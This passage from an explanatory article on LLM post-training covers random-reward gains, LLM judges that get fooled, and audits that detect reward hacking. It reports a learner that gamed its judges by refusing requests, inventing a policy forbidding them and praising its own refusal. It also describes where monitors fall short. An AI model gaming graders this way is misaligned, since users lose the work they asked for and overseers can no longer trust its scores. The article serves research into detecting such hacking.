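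Their explanation is that strong models write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. If n of 16 answers are right, correct rewards give the right answers n(16 − n)/16 units of reinforcement, which is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are. Random rewards give them no net reinforcement on average, so they lose that full amount. The formula can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

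The newest evidence suggests that how much a model gains from random rewards depends on its earlier training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general training and one from slightly later, after some training on more specialized data. They trained both copies on identical answers with identical random rewards. On answers written by the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. On answers written by the later copy, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

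Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. One OLMo copy's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the instruction to solve a maths problem was left in, but never exceeded 23% without it. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers can't explain these gains. However, 68.5% was the best of 32 runs, and a developer without an answer key couldn't tell which run was best, so they couldn't reliably get this gain.

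Contamination and prompt format probably explain much of the Qwen result, and the OLMo experiments suggest that random training can also bring out skills a model already has. All of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Plain DPO has no clipping, but a DPO learner could still gain from leaked answers or from adjusting to a prompt format. It is therefore safest to measure the true score on questions written after the learner's original training. Generating problems, as Wu and colleagues did, provides a fresh set for every round.

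### When the independent judge is wrong too

On open-ended tasks, the independent grader is usually another language model, and a learner can get undeserved high scores from it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of true scores. They used its ratings to train smaller judges, trained learners against those judges with reinforcement learning, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the learners' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

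When the training judges gave a score directly, the large model detected the drift. Its scores fell while the training judge's scores rose nearly to the maximum. With judges that reasoned before scoring, both scores rose, but a Llama-3.1-8B learner had found a trick that worked on both judges. It refused the request, invented a policy that forbade the request, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers, and all of them used this strategy.

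The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 gave the learner a score of 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

The successful judges had learned from the large model's written reasoning, which may have taught them its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that step, the large model again exposed the hacking. A grader with no link to the training verifier is therefore a better choice, but GPT-4.1's failure shows that this isn't enough. A person reading a few answers would have noticed the refusals at once. If a trick appears in a tenth of answers, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including it.

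Human grading is impractical for detecting small changes. For a task like planning a museum exhibit, the best available true score may come from an expert who chooses between the current learner's plan and an earlier copy's without knowing which is which. Detecting a 60–40 preference with 80% power takes about 200 such comparisons, and detecting a 55–45 preference takes about 800. Experts could catch a serious decline this way, but they would probably miss slow drift for several rounds.

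### Automated audits

An AI agent can read far more answers than a person can. Wang and colleagues built one that searches a training log for reward hacking. The agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores. Those scores include a planted bonus, and the agent doesn't see the scores without it. It compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different points in training, and narrows down when it began.

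The agent flagged all six hacked runs in the test and cost about five cents per run. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 updates on average. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced points, missed three of the six runs. The general-purpose coding agent Claude Code also flagged all six, but some versions put the start of hacking far too early, in one case at update 158 instead of 460.

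This test was small and fairly easy. All six runs used the same four-billion-parameter learner, and each had a single planted bias. Wang and colleagues left out two runs in which the learner never exploited the bias, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. A program that flagged every run would also have scored six out of six. The agent also had complete logs, so it could compare early answers with fully hacked ones, which an agent watching a live run couldn't do at the start. Gupta and Joshi report weaker results for a different detector on coding agents. Its F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts, but stayed between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

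Developers already audit large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regular audits of agents' work during reinforcement learning and a grader that sets the reward for confirmed hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout. In *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four hacks, all on the same faulty task. Every suspicious case got an independent second review, which reduces false alarms but can't catch hacks that the first missed. Both figures are therefore minimums. Neither project tested whether stopping at a certain hack rate would have produced a better model.
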